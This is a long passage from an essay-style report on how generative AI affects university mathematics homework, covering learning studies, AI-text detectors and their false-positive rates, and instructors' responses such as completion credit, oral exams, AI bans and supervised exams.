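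In a language-learning experiment at the University of Nottingham, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores, so advice alone may not be enough. Microsoft, which sells AI, also warns in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots without safeguards can harm critical thinking.

It is much less clear how much it helps students to try a problem before asking AI for help. The Harvard tutor encouraged this, and GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the student's work before helping, but both tools differed from an ordinary chatbot in other ways. An economics experiment in Berlin gives some evidence against making students wait. Students who could question an AI tutor throughout the session scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the textbook. For those who first had to read alone for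 ten minutes, the gain was 0.13 standard deviations and could have been chance. But reading for ten minutes is different from attempting a proof.

The kind of test matters at least as much. AI nearly always improves work that students do with it, so a study that measures learning by homework done with AI will almost always find that AI helps. An instructor who looks only at homework scores would also mistake better homework for more learning.

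### Why students misjudge what they have learned

Students in Turkey who practised with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

Students usually judge their progress by how well their practice is going. Solving a problem is a fairly good sign that a student can solve the next one, but only if they solved it themselves. With AI, students can produce correct work equally fast whether or not they understand it, so they don't get stuck, which would have warned them that they didn't understand.

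Effort can also make students underestimate how much they have learned. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier research, by a team that included Kestin, in which Harvard physics students learned more from active classes than from polished lectures but felt that they had learned less. In the essay experiment, AI access raised students' test scores without raising their own ratings of how much they knew. So students don't always overrate AI, but their sense of how much they have learned is unreliable.

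Completion credit could make this worse. When homework is graded for correctness, a student who works alone can see from a low mark in week three that something is wrong. Under completion credit, the same student gets full marks for a page of errors and no warning. A student who copies gets no warning under either system. Short supervised quizzes would warn both students before the midterm.

### From one session to a semester of proofs

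The experiment closest to Borcherds's situation was in the Carnegie Mellon proof course, where AI tools raised homework scores slightly but made no significant difference to scores on the next exam. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment and covers 148 students.

This is weak evidence that AI does no harm. With about 74 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only exam differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a loss as big as the one in Turkey. Also, the chatbot gave finished proofs only to students who kept asking for them.

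The Turkish problems were also very different from proofs. One asked for the equation of a line through a given point and parallel to another line. Copying that answer teaches almost nothing, while a proof at least shows how an argument works, and mathematicians learn a lot from reading proofs. But reading a proof gives no practice in finding the idea behind it, which exams test. The loss of learning from copying proofs could therefore be larger or smaller than the loss in Turkey.

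Test scores in the East Carolina homework experiment had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a loss of 0.19 standard deviations would be 2.3 exam points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who used AI to get answers scored 0.36 standard deviations below the group without AI, which would be 4.3 points on the same scale. Both losses are smaller than the six points in the worked example, and both are below the 5.75 points at which copying no longer raises a student's grade when homework is graded for correctness. If short experiments are a good guide, the incentive Borcherds describes is stronger than in the example.

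Short experiments may not be a good guide, because damage can build up over time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that Chinese secondary students' exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months of starting to use AI. The loss was small in the first month. On entrance exams, which test several years of work, it took about two years to reach its full size. Mathematics is also cumulative, so a student who copied the problem sets on limits will struggle with continuity.

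The researchers estimated that monthly exam results fell by 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or about 0.7 by the more usual measure for a single subject. Even 0.7 would be more than eight points in the worked example, enough that students would lose more than they gained by copying homework under any marking rule. But the students in China chose whether to start using AI, and a teenager who starts using it to do homework may be losing interest in school anyway.

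Free choice also makes the Chinese study more realistic. In Turkey, staff watched to make sure that students with GPT Tutor didn't open other websites. A student in a dormitory can leave a tutor that only gives hints and get the whole proof from another chatbot. About 81 percent of the AI users in China finished homework so fast that Strömberg and colleagues think they were outsourcing it. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did about as well as those students in exams.

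### Using AI to improve ungraded practice

A more hopeful view is that AI can improve the practice students get from homework that isn't marked for correctness. A student stuck late at night, who would once have given up or waited days for office hours, can now ask why a step fails and get an answer at once. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, argue that homework needs feedback and follow-up questions to be fully useful. Giving credit for completion can remove the grader's feedback, but AI could replace much of it, probably faster.

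*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people practising mathematics. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those without help. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested live tutoring with 165 British students. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4 percent with almost no changes. Students tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone.

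In both cases, though, the researchers or tutors controlled the kind of help students got, whereas students using AI freely have to limit it themselves. Even controlled help may not improve learning, since students using GPT Tutor solved more than twice as much in practice but did no better in the exam.

Completion credit makes that easier for students who want to learn, but does much less for those who just want to finish. An instructor could help by asking for something a finished answer doesn't show, such as a note on where the student got stuck and what they asked AI. Some students would have AI write the note too, but since correct answers earn no marks, it is less work to admit "I couldn't do part (b)."

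## Whether graders and detectors can recognise AI work

Borcherds is largely right that there is no easy way to tell AI's mathematics from a student's. AI now makes too few mistakes for graders to recognise its work by them, and in the newest test on mathematics, a leading commercial detector missed two-thirds of the proofs AI had written. But AI's proofs have a recognisable style, and researchers have trained a detector that catches more than 90 percent of them in research papers. If it worked as well on homework, an instructor could forbid AI and keep grading for correctness.

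### What AI can do with university mathematics

The best current models can probably solve almost everything on an ordinary undergraduate problem set. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) tested leading models on 100 final-exam problems from 11 undergraduate mathematics subjects at Peking University. It concluded that the best models could handle a significant portion of graduate-level mathematics, but warned that some of the problems might have appeared in their training. This possible overlap matters less for homework than for judging how well AI reasons, because many textbook exercises also have solutions online, and a student can copy an answer whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from training data.

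Models were much weaker not long ago. The same survey cites results showing that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, proved 71 percent of the problems on a graduate algebra test but only 33 percent on a harder test at the level of PhD qualifying exams. Even so, homework scores were already close to perfect in the Calculus III course that Wang and colleagues studied that year.

Two research results from 2026 show the upper end of AI's mathematical ability. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*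 (Pagel, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Alpöge steered Claude through repeated attempts, which nobody does for homework, and students often use cheaper models. These differences hardly matter, because a linear algebra exercise is so much easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why mistakes stopped being a clue

*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) is a good record of older AI models' mistakes. The researchers submitted AI answers to two take-home exams in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. Each exam had four exercises that required proofs. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 46 and 56 percent and failed both exams. OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months later, scored 62 and 92 percent and passed both.

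GPT-4o made unjustified claims in seven of the eight exercises, and o1-preview in three. GPT-4o presented invalid arguments as sound in six exercises, and o1-preview in one. A mistake reveals AI work only if students rarely make it. The revealing mistake was a page of fluent, confident reasoning that was logically unsound, because students who don't understand a problem usually sound confused.

o1-preview was among the first models that developers trained to reason at length before answering. Its successors do this much better and can correct many errors before the student sees an answer, so graders now mostly get correct work from AI. Suppose AI solves a standard exercise 98 percent of the time and a good student solves it 90 percent of the time. AI is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the student to produce a right answer, which tells a grader almost nothing.

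Unusual problems don't help much either. One ETH exercise disguised a well-known problem about logical formulas as a question about electrical circuits, but o1-preview still identified the underlying mathematics and solved it well. A strange but correct method can be a clue to AI use, like the convoluted proof in Serrano's midterm papers at Brown, but AI may not use one.

### Whether graders can tell

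The ETH graders, who were PhD students and top students from earlier years, didn't know about the experiment. Each exam had two AI scripts among more than 120 from students. One grader became suspicious while marking. All the others said they couldn't tell the AI answers from the students', even after the researchers revealed which were which.

The researchers had lightly tidied the AI answers because they found the originals easy to tell apart from student work. Graders would therefore probably catch some students who paste in answers carelessly, and might catch more if they knew to look for AI. But students could have used AI on these exams too, in which case the graders were partly comparing AI answers with other AI answers.

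An experiment at the University of Reading, published in 2024, had a similar result in psychology. Markers missed nearly all the AI-written exam answers that researchers submitted under invented students' names. Ding and colleagues cite a contrary result, in which human evaluators could still recognise AI-written code for university physics assignments. All of this work used models that are now at least two years old.

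Graders who know their students have evidence besides the homework itself. If a student who can't start a proof in class hands in a flawless one every week, the instructor has good reason to ask about it. In a large course, though, the grader may never have met the student.

### How detectors judge a text

AI detectors work in one of two main ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since AI tends to choose likelier words than people do. Others are trained on many texts by people and many by AI. Both kinds give a text a score and label it AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more AI text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

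Both methods rely on the writer having choices. An essay on the French Revolution could begin in thousands of ways, and AI's habits affect which one it picks. Differentiating *x*² sin *x* leaves much less choice, since nearly everyone who gets it right writes 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*, whether or not they used AI. A short proof allows only slightly more variation. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, most people call the numbers 2*a* and 2*b*, add them and take out the factor of 2.

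### The newest tests

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran the most relevant test in *SnapJudge*. They removed one human-written passage of proof or prose at a time from mathematical research papers that predate ChatGPT, and had one of 15 AI models write a replacement using the rest of the paper as context. They then checked which version various detectors flagged.

Two detectors that measure how predictable a text is were set to flag 0.1 percent of human passages. They caught 0.1 percent of the proofs by the strongest models, which is no better than chance. Pangram 4, a commercial detector trained on examples, caught 69 percent of the prose but only 32 percent of the proofs. It caught 66 percent of the proofs when the researchers relaxed its threshold to allow the same 0.1 percent rate of false positives.

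The researchers' own detector, SnapJudge, did much better. It works from an image of the typeset page, which preserves the layout of the formulas, and it caught 92 percent of the proofs, including over 80 percent of those that consisted mainly of formulas. Removing the formulas made a related detector perform much worse, so AI's style extends to its notation. Longer proofs evidently leave more room for style than the short examples above.

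SnapJudge is much less certain to work on homework. Mathematicians writing a paper choose their own notation and decide how much to explain, while a homework question often fixes the notation and sometimes the method. Huang and colleagues also left out AI proofs shorter than 50 words, which would exclude a lot of homework. They trained SnapJudge on typeset papers by professionals, so its false-positive rate on students' handwritten proofs could be quite different. However, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.02 percent of human texts in tests on other kinds of writing, such as peer reviews.

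Detectors can also miss text from new AI models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers from lists of their key points. Pangram 3.3.2, which the company has since retired, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as AI-written. But it missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. A detector the researchers trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

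SnapJudge seems to handle unfamiliar models better. A smaller version caught 88 percent of proofs when it had trained on all the models, and 81 percent when the researchers left the model they were testing out of the training data. Still, an instructor can't assume that a detector will work on a model released later in the term.

Detectors have done much better in some tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and a set of texts by recent AI models, and neither detector made a mistake. But 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 1.5 percent.

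| Test | Detector | Kind of text | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pangram 4, usual labels | Proofs in research papers | 32% | One passage |
| Huang and colleagues | Pangram 4, relaxed threshold | Proofs in research papers | 66% | 0.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | SnapJudge | Proofs in research papers | 92% | 0.1% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | Scientific abstracts | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | 0.02% |
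| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | General writing | 100% | None of 200 |

### How many accusations would be false

The likelihood that a flagged student used AI depends on both the detector and how many students are using AI. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written scripts and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones, and an instructor runs it on 200 scripts.

| | 100 scripts by AI | 10 scripts by AI |
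|---|---|---|
| Correct accusations | 90 | 9 |
| False accusations | 2 | About 4 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 2% | 30% |

The detector is the same in both classes, but the second has 190 honest scripts that it could wrongly flag and only 10 AI scripts, so nearly a third of the students it flags there are innocent. Instructors with mostly honest classes therefore have the most reason to distrust a flag.

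Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would reduce false accusations in the second class to about one for every five such assignments. But if 40 honest students each write ten proofs a week for 12 weeks, a detector with that error rate that checks every proof will wrongly flag about five of the 4,800.

The instructor could act only on repeated flags. This would work well if the detector's errors were spread randomly among students, but an honest student whose style resembles AI's may be flagged repeatedly. Nakajima and Mizuno cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often than others.

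Washington State University's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). A university memo assumed a false-positive rate of 1 percent and estimated that almost 1,500 flags were probably wrong. The estimate applies that rate to all the assignments, so it is slightly too high if students used AI for some of them. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

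### What a score of 33 percent leaves unsettled

Zvezdelina Stankova, a colleague of Borcherds who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an op-ed for the San Francisco Standard arguing that some of her calculus students couldn't do middle school mathematics. Journalists at the Daily Californian thought the op-ed sounded like AI, so in August 2026 they ran it through Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram indicated that AI had generated or assisted with 33 percent of it, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Does Using AI to Edit an Op-Ed on Students' Math Skills*.

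Stankova said she had used AI to help edit the piece and find documents, but that she and her team had done all the analysis. She estimated that the work took several hundred hours, including about 80 of her own. The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* quotes Hannes Bajohr, who teaches German at Berkeley, as saying the episode "seems like deception" because she hadn't disclosed her use of AI when the piece came out.

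The 33 percent score is compatible with Stankova's account, but also with a much less flattering one. "Generated or assisted" could mean that AI tidied a third of her sentences or that it wrote a third of the article from nothing. Some of the 33 percent could also be a mistake. The Next Web calls the score a probability estimate, which would mean a one-in-three chance that she used AI, but the Guardian's description suggests it is a share of the text. Only Stankova's own statement established that she had used AI.

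Labels for mixed text are also less reliable. In tests described in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled human essays "AI", but their false-positive rates were higher when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use.

A student whose first language is Chinese could easily end up in Stankova's position by finding a proof alone and then asking AI to correct the English. The marks are for the mathematics, which is the student's own, but a detector analyses the writing. Whether a flag would be a mistake depends on the course's rule about editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in tests of detectors, where a flag on a lightly edited text can count as a success or a false alarm.

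There has been some progress in distinguishing text that AI polished from text that AI wrote. Even at a very strict threshold, the original SnapJudge flagged between 17 and 42 percent of human-written peer reviews that AI had polished. Huang and colleagues then trained a version with a separate category for polished text. It labelled only 0.1 percent of AI-polished proofs as AI-generated, and it recognised about 80 percent of the proofs that AI had written. But the researchers used a single standard instruction to polish those proofs, and real editing is more varied.

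### What detectors could still do

A detector that misses most AI proofs can still be useful on homework. Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of proofs, but if its misses were independent, a student who copied ten proofs would have only about a 2 percent chance of getting them all past it. The misses probably aren't independent, since Pangram may be bad at recognising a particular model. Still, heavy users of AI would run a real risk of being flagged, which might deter some. An instructor could respond to a flag by asking the student to explain the proof, which would do an honest student little harm.

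Detector results, like exam averages, are better evidence about a class than about any one student. If SnapJudge's error rates stayed the same on homework and it flagged 30 of 200 scripts, the instructor could estimate that AI had written about 32 of them, without accusing anyone. This would be an easy way for Borcherds to measure how widespread AI use is in his own courses, though someone would first have to measure the error rates on student work. Proofs that students wrote in supervised exams would provide good human examples.

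Another approach is to design homework so that copying shows. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) makes subtle changes to exercises that steer AI towards particular wrong answers without changing the task for students. It then tests statistically whether a student's answers look more like independent work or copies of AI's. It estimates that this catches at least 95 percent of students who copy blindly and wrongly flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones. These figures depend on assumptions about how students answer, and the method looks better suited to questions with definite answers than to proofs. It would let graders recognise AI work by its characteristic mistakes again, though instructors might have to redesign the exercises whenever a better model came out.

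## How other instructors and universities have responded

Some instructors have stopped grading homework for correctness, as Borcherds did. Others quiz students on their homework or make them explain it aloud. Some ban AI, and others allow it but assign different work. Few are waiting for better AI detectors. Hardly anyone has measured the results of these changes. No account compares exam scores before and after, so the evidence is mostly the opinions of instructors and a few of their students.

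### Completion credit at Caltech

Yi Ni, who has taught mathematics at Caltech for 17 years, seems to have made the same change as Borcherds. Business Insider reported in November 2026, under a headline that ponder reproduces, that the professor of an introductory class "no longer grades homework". As with Borcherds, the headline made the change sound more drastic than it was. According to a short item on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Ni doesn't mark answers right or wrong but still checks that students have done the work.

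Ni gives much the same reasons and adds that AI leaves almost no trace in mathematics homework because the work is mostly symbols and calculation. That is probably true of short exercises, although the detector SnapJudge found AI's style in research proofs that were mostly formulas.

One student said he had chosen to give up AI because he wanted to master the material, and that relying on AI would make him worse at exams. Completion credit is meant for students like him, who do their homework with the exam in mind. But he is one student at a very selective university, and classmates who paste in answers had little reason to volunteer to talk to a reporter. DoNews also discloses that an AI model wrote its item, so small details could be wrong. The item gives no exam results or homework submission rates.

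How well completion credit works may depend on what counts as complete. In one Stanford course (2026), students get full homework marks if they indicate that they tried to understand and answer each question. They must also visit a teaching assistant's office hours at least twice, which gives staff a chance to hear how they think.

Other courses still grade homework for correctness. Purdue University's *Ground Rules for MA 165 Fall 2026 PIN* (2026) allots 200 of a calculus course's 830 points to 33 online assignments and 600 to quizzes and exams. Under this scheme, the student in the earlier worked example would get a higher grade by copying unless missing the practice lowered their quiz and exam scores by more than 7.7 points. The threshold in the original example was 5.75 points.

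### Quizzes on the homework

Northern Illinois University's advice on ungraded homework and in-class quizzes is mainly for courses such as algebra and precalculus, where students need to become fast and accurate. The university suggests tutoring or a new test, rather than a penalty, when a student does much better on homework than on quizzes. It also suggests showing students data from earlier classes on how practice relates to exam results.

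This advice comes without reported results. The closest evidence is from the Air Force Academy, before AI, where quizzes based on ungraded homework kept some students practising, but fewer than graded homework did.

Hanumant Singh, who teaches robotics to graduate students, lets them use AI on homework and quizzes them in person on each assignment. Northeastern University's *This robotics professor has a new strategy for AI era homework* (2026) explains that the lower of the two scores counts. A student who hands in perfect code written by Claude but scores 60 on the quiz gets 60 for the assignment.

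The rule doesn't completely remove the advantage of using AI. A student who would get 75 on the homework alone and 85 on the quiz ends up with 75. If the same student had AI do the homework, the grade would be the quiz score, which is higher than 75 unless the missed practice lowers it by ten points or more. Singh allows AI, so this may not bother him, but in a course that forbids it, honest students would still be at a disadvantage.

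One of Singh's students said the quizzes made him ask himself whether he really understood his work. Another said the approach resembled how she had used AI in a job. Both spoke to their own university's news site, which did not report any scores. Students answer the quiz questions on their phones, which would be risky in a slower test because a phone can run a chatbot.

### Oral exams

An oral exam tests understanding more directly, because the examiner can ask why a step works. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final with an oral exam in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. *Building Deeper Learning Through Oral Exams* (Bartnett, 2025) describes 30-minute video calls in which Gressman first asked students what they wanted to talk about. He then asked a prepared question related to their answer, followed up where he wasn't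 sure they understood, and typed notes on a shared screen so they could correct him.

Gressman says this gives him a better sense of what students know and leaves them with fewer questions about their grades. He has kept the format with few changes. The video calls may be less secure now than in 2020, because a student can have a chatbot listen and suggest answers.

At the University of Pennsylvania, Robin Pemantle gives calculus students an exam in which they work through an easier and a harder problem at the board. He can nudge a student who gets stuck, and he gives partial credit for good reasoning that doesn't reach the answer. The exam used to be compulsory. According to Penn Today, it is now an optional part of the final exam grade, and many students choose it.

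Chris Schaffer's biomedical engineering course at Cornell is closer to Borcherds's problem because it concerns homework. Gecker (2026) reports in *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* that students hand in written problem sets several times a semester and then answer questions about them for 20 minutes. Schaffer and his teaching assistants grade only the conversation. Students who used AI can still do well if they understand the solution, so they will at least have learned something, although explaining a proof is easier than finding one.

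The main cost is staff time:

| Course | Students | Time per student | Staff time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressman, mathematics, Penn | About 20 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Pemantle, calculus, Penn | About 50 | 15 minutes | 15 hours |
| Karen Tani, legal history, Penn | About 140 | About 10 minutes | 24 hours, shared with assistants |
| Schaffer, biomedical engineering, Cornell | 70 | 20 minutes | About 23 hours, shared with assistants |
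| Another engineering course, Cornell | 180 | 4 minutes | 12 hours |

*Figures from Bartnett and Gecker. Gressman's class size, Tani's time per student and the Cornell hours are simple calculations from their other figures.*

Schaffer's staff no longer mark the written work, which offsets some of that time. Weekly homework is harder to cover, because ten-minute conversations with 40 students every week for 12 weeks would take 80 hours. An instructor could instead talk to five students picked at random each week, which would take 50 minutes. Each student would be picked once or twice on average without knowing when, so they would have a reason to understand every problem set.

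Pemantle doubts that his exam would suit a much larger class, writing in *Making Assessment Meaningful and Fun* that it might take too much time. Panos Ipeirotis at New York University has tried to solve this by having AI conduct the exam. Students log in from home, and the AI uses a clone of a professor's voice to ask about their group project and give hints if they stumble. Ipeirotis grades the exams separately, also with AI's help. Gecker reports mixed reactions, and one student complained of odd pauses and being asked several questions at once. Unsupervised students could also use a second chatbot to answer the first.

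Nearly all the evidence that oral exams work comes from instructors' impressions. Bartnett reports one result, from a biochemistry course taught by Ruth Elliott. Elliott promised students that a 15-minute oral exam would count only if it raised their grade, and it raised everyone's. But students knew in advance which two papers she might ask about, so the oral exam may have been easier than the rest of the final.

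Oral exams can also be unfair. Students get different questions and different amounts of help, and the examiner knows who they are, so bias can affect marks more easily than when written exams are marked anonymously. Tani grades everyone on a fixed rubric and gives most students the same mark, which limits the unfairness but also makes the exam less useful for telling students apart.

### Denmark's oral defences

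In August 2026 Denmark made oral defences a national requirement for some high school work. *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* (Orie, 2026) reports that the rule covers all exams written at home. *Gymnasieelevers skærme skal overvåges i kamp mod AI-snyd* (B.T., 2026) specifically describes a defence of the SSO, a major written project in the hf programme, which is one of several routes through upper secondary school. Both accounts could be right if the SSO was the last home-written exam without a defence.

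The education minister, Magnus Heunicke, said schools had a problem with AI cheating and needed to act now. The government is also introducing software that monitors students' screens during exams, and encouraging schools to have students do more written work on site under supervision.

Denmark's rule doesn't apply to weekly mathematics homework. A single defence of a large project takes much less time than a conversation about every problem set, so it is easier to require across a country. It is too early to know the rule's results.

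### Banning AI

Berkeley's law school has banned AI, though instructors can opt out without giving a reason and students may still use it to tutor themselves and prepare for class. In an interview reproduced on TaxProf Blog, Chris Hoofnagle said misconduct cases had increased under the old policy, which allowed AI for brainstorming and correcting grammar. Students accused of plagiarism would say they had only corrected their grammar, and the school found this hard to answer. He also said AI can now write a graduate-level research paper in minutes.

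The ban does remove that excuse, because the school only has to show that a student used AI on graded work, not how they used it. But the school still needs evidence of use. An MIT committee (2026) that studied AI in teaching for five months considers it essentially impossible to police AI as a study aid outside class. It warns that a complete ban risks both undetected violations and false accusations.

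Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that the Berkeley policy exempts faculty, contains ambiguities it can't resolve, and denies students supervised practice with tools their profession already uses. Hoofnagle replies to the last point that first-year students need to learn legal analysis before they can judge AI's version of it, and that Berkeley later offers many courses on using AI in legal work. Chandler also criticises the ban on uploading course materials to AI. He has the better argument here, because the school allows students to use AI as a tutor but doesn't let them give it the materials they are studying.

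The policy took effect only in summer 2026, and neither Hoofnagle nor Chandler offers evidence about its effects on learning.

Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern studies at Penn, bans AI but tells students that she can't enforce the ban. She also tells them that they will have to discuss each paper with her for 15 to 20 minutes. Students who wrote their own papers can expect a pleasant conversation, while the others will have to do a lot of extra preparation.

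### Allowing AI and changing the work

Berkeley's Academic Senate offers instructors three model AI policies: "Full AI", "Some AI" and "No AI". The Daily Californian collected 36 course policies, and 18 of them followed "Some AI", which lets students make limited use of AI but not pass off its work as their own. Some instructors refused to share their policies, so the sample may not represent the whole university.

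In Bioengineering 140L, one of the two courses that encourage AI, students are responsible for anything it gets wrong. The instructor, Chris Anderson, also uses software that personalises the questions to make them harder for AI to answer. The other, an information management course, encourages AI on a group project and take-home finals, but not on assignments that teach the basics. The paper doesn't report how students do in either course.

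Computer Science 161 requires students to mark which answers contain material from AI. This rule depends on their honesty, and if they lose marks for disclosing AI use, it has the same flaw that Borcherds sees in grading for correctness. Some Berkeley instructors can make a student they suspect take an exam on the same material, which is a better safeguard because it would let an innocent student clear their name.

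MIT's committee recommends that every course choose a policy from a common menu and explain the reason for it:

| Policy | What students may do | Where the committee thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Use AI for anything | Courses graded mainly through AI-free work in class, or assignments that AI use doesn't undermine |
| Limited | Get explanations, editing and debugging, but not solutions | Courses where independent problem solving is central |
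| Required | Use AI in the way the instructor specifies | Assignments that teach students to work with AI |
| Prohibited | Nothing with AI | No suitable courses named |

Borcherds's course would fit the first policy, because most of the grade comes from exams taken without AI. The committee expects limited use to suit many MIT courses, but admits it requires the most care, since students and instructors disagree about what counts as support. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) passed the main recommendations on to teaching staff in August.

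The committee based its report on listening sessions, research into other universities' policies, and surveys, including one of its own with a 12 percent response rate. These sources describe how people use AI and feel about it, but they don't test whether any of the four policies improves learning. The committee remarks that "no one seems to have it all figured out".

If correct answers earn marks, allowing AI gives an advantage to students who can pay for better models, a problem that bans avoid, at least in theory. Some MIT students can pay $200 a month or more for the best models, while others can't. MIT gives everyone up to $30 of credit a month, which may not be enough for demanding work. Completion credit also avoids the problem, because using a better model doesn't raise a student's mark.

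Some instructors have also changed what they assign. Al Rabanera, a high school mathematics teacher in California, now uses poster projects and in-class design challenges instead of routine problem sets, and often has students write their own word problems, according to LA School Report. AI can write word problems too, so the in-class work is probably more reliable evidence of what students can do on their own.

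Dan Sarofian-Butin, who teaches education at Merrimack College, used to base about 80 percent of the grade on papers. In *GenAI has destroyed grading* (2026), he says 80 percent now comes from 300-word reflections that students write after every session. He reads them all himself, in classes of 50 to 150 students. At a minute each, 150 reflections would take two and a half hours per session. He believes his students are thriving, but he still has to check that AI isn't writing the reflections.

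MIT's committee also considered what would happen if the university had no grades, and concluded that many of the incentives to cheat with AI would disappear. This extends Borcherds's argument from homework to all grading. The committee also opposes limits on the number of A's because they would give students more reason to cut corners. Harvard will start capping A's for undergraduates in autumn 2027, according to Higher Ed Dive.

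### The move to in-person exams

Borcherds is one of many instructors who now rely more on supervised exams. *Princeton in Shambles Over AI Cheating* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Princeton is ending its 133-year practice of unsupervised exams because of AI cheating. Caltech, which also has an honor code, has introduced in-person exams as one response to worries about outside help, according to The California Tech's *Seeking Student Perspectives on the Honor Code and In-Person Exams* (2026). Jure Leskovec, an AI researcher at Stanford, has gone back to handwritten exams. He told Fortune (2025) that AI is like a calculator because allowing either one changes the exam.

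These exams take work to run. One data science course at UC Berkeley (2026) gave a paper midterm to three groups. Most students took it together, students with disability accommodations took it in another room at the same time, and a third group took it the next day. With a later sitting, instructors have to either write new questions or place a lot of trust in students not to pass on the old ones.

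Replacing graded homework with exams can make things harder for disabled students. Students entitled to extra time can take longer over homework, but in an exam they need a supervised room for longer. A student who can't write by hand needs a computer, so staff must make an exception to the device ban and check that the computer can't access AI. The Stanford course that gives completion credit asks students for ten days' notice before a midterm or quiz. That is manageable for two exams a term, but if the first quiz were at the end of week two, students would have to give notice in the first few days of the course.

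Oral exams can be more flexible. *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*, published in Faculty Focus, describes an instructor who let students choose their day and examined a sick student by video. Only one of the 71 students needed a disability accommodation, a memory guide. The exams might have gone differently in a class with a student who stammers, and one instructor's experience can't show how disabled students' grades change when exams count for more.

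Another concern is anxiety, since a bad day affects a student's grade more when exams make up most of it. The evidence is also anecdotal, and most of it concerns oral exams. A mathematician writing for the American Mathematical Society lists students' initial fear among the drawbacks. Several of Schaffer's students told Gecker that they were nervous at first but came to prefer the format. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell staff to give oral exams, recommends explaining the format in advance and starting with easy questions. She adds that a quiet student sometimes speaks up for the first time in a one-to-one conversation. These accounts are encouraging, but students who hated the experience may be less willing to discuss it with a journalist.

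### What a timed exam leaves out

MIT's committee makes the most serious objection to relying on exams. If quick tests decide the grade, students have less reason to work on the long, difficult problem sets that build their skill. The committee also worries that an MIT degree might no longer mean that a graduate can solve hard problems independently, because a student could do well on exams without that ability.

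This applies especially to proofs. A three-hour exam with six questions allows half an hour for each, so an instructor can't set a problem that needs two days and several failed attempts. Mathematicians spend much of their time on problems like that.

The mathematician writing for the American Mathematical Society describes a method for small classes in introductory proof, real analysis and geometry, in which students take an exam home and then sit an oral exam. The take-home exam gives them time for long proofs, and the oral exam can show whether they understand what they wrote. Gu, who teaches mathematics at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, keeps written and coding homework at 40 percent of the grade but bases another 50 percent on two oral exams in which students defend their code.

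The MIT committee reports that several instructors want supervised rooms where students could work on longer assignments or exams, using paper or computers without AI. Instructors could then assign longer problems without an oral exam, but the university would have to find the space and pay people to staff it.

Supervision doesn't stop all cheating. A Jewish World Review story about the Brown take-home exam warns of new devices that complicate testing, including "innocent-looking calculators". Berkeley's data science course bans even ordinary calculators, along with phones and laptops, so a disguised one wouldn't be allowed. Smart glasses are harder to ban because many students need glasses to read the exam. None of these sources estimates how common such devices are, but using one in front of a supervisor is surely riskier than using a chatbot at home.

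### Short tests and second chances

Instructors can make exams less daunting by giving more of them. Suppose tests make up half the course grade and a student scores 20 points below their usual level on one bad day. That lowers their course grade by 10 points if the only test is a final, but by only one point if there are ten equally weighted quizzes. Purdue's calculus course has 11 quizzes and drops the lowest, so one bad quiz doesn't affect the grade.

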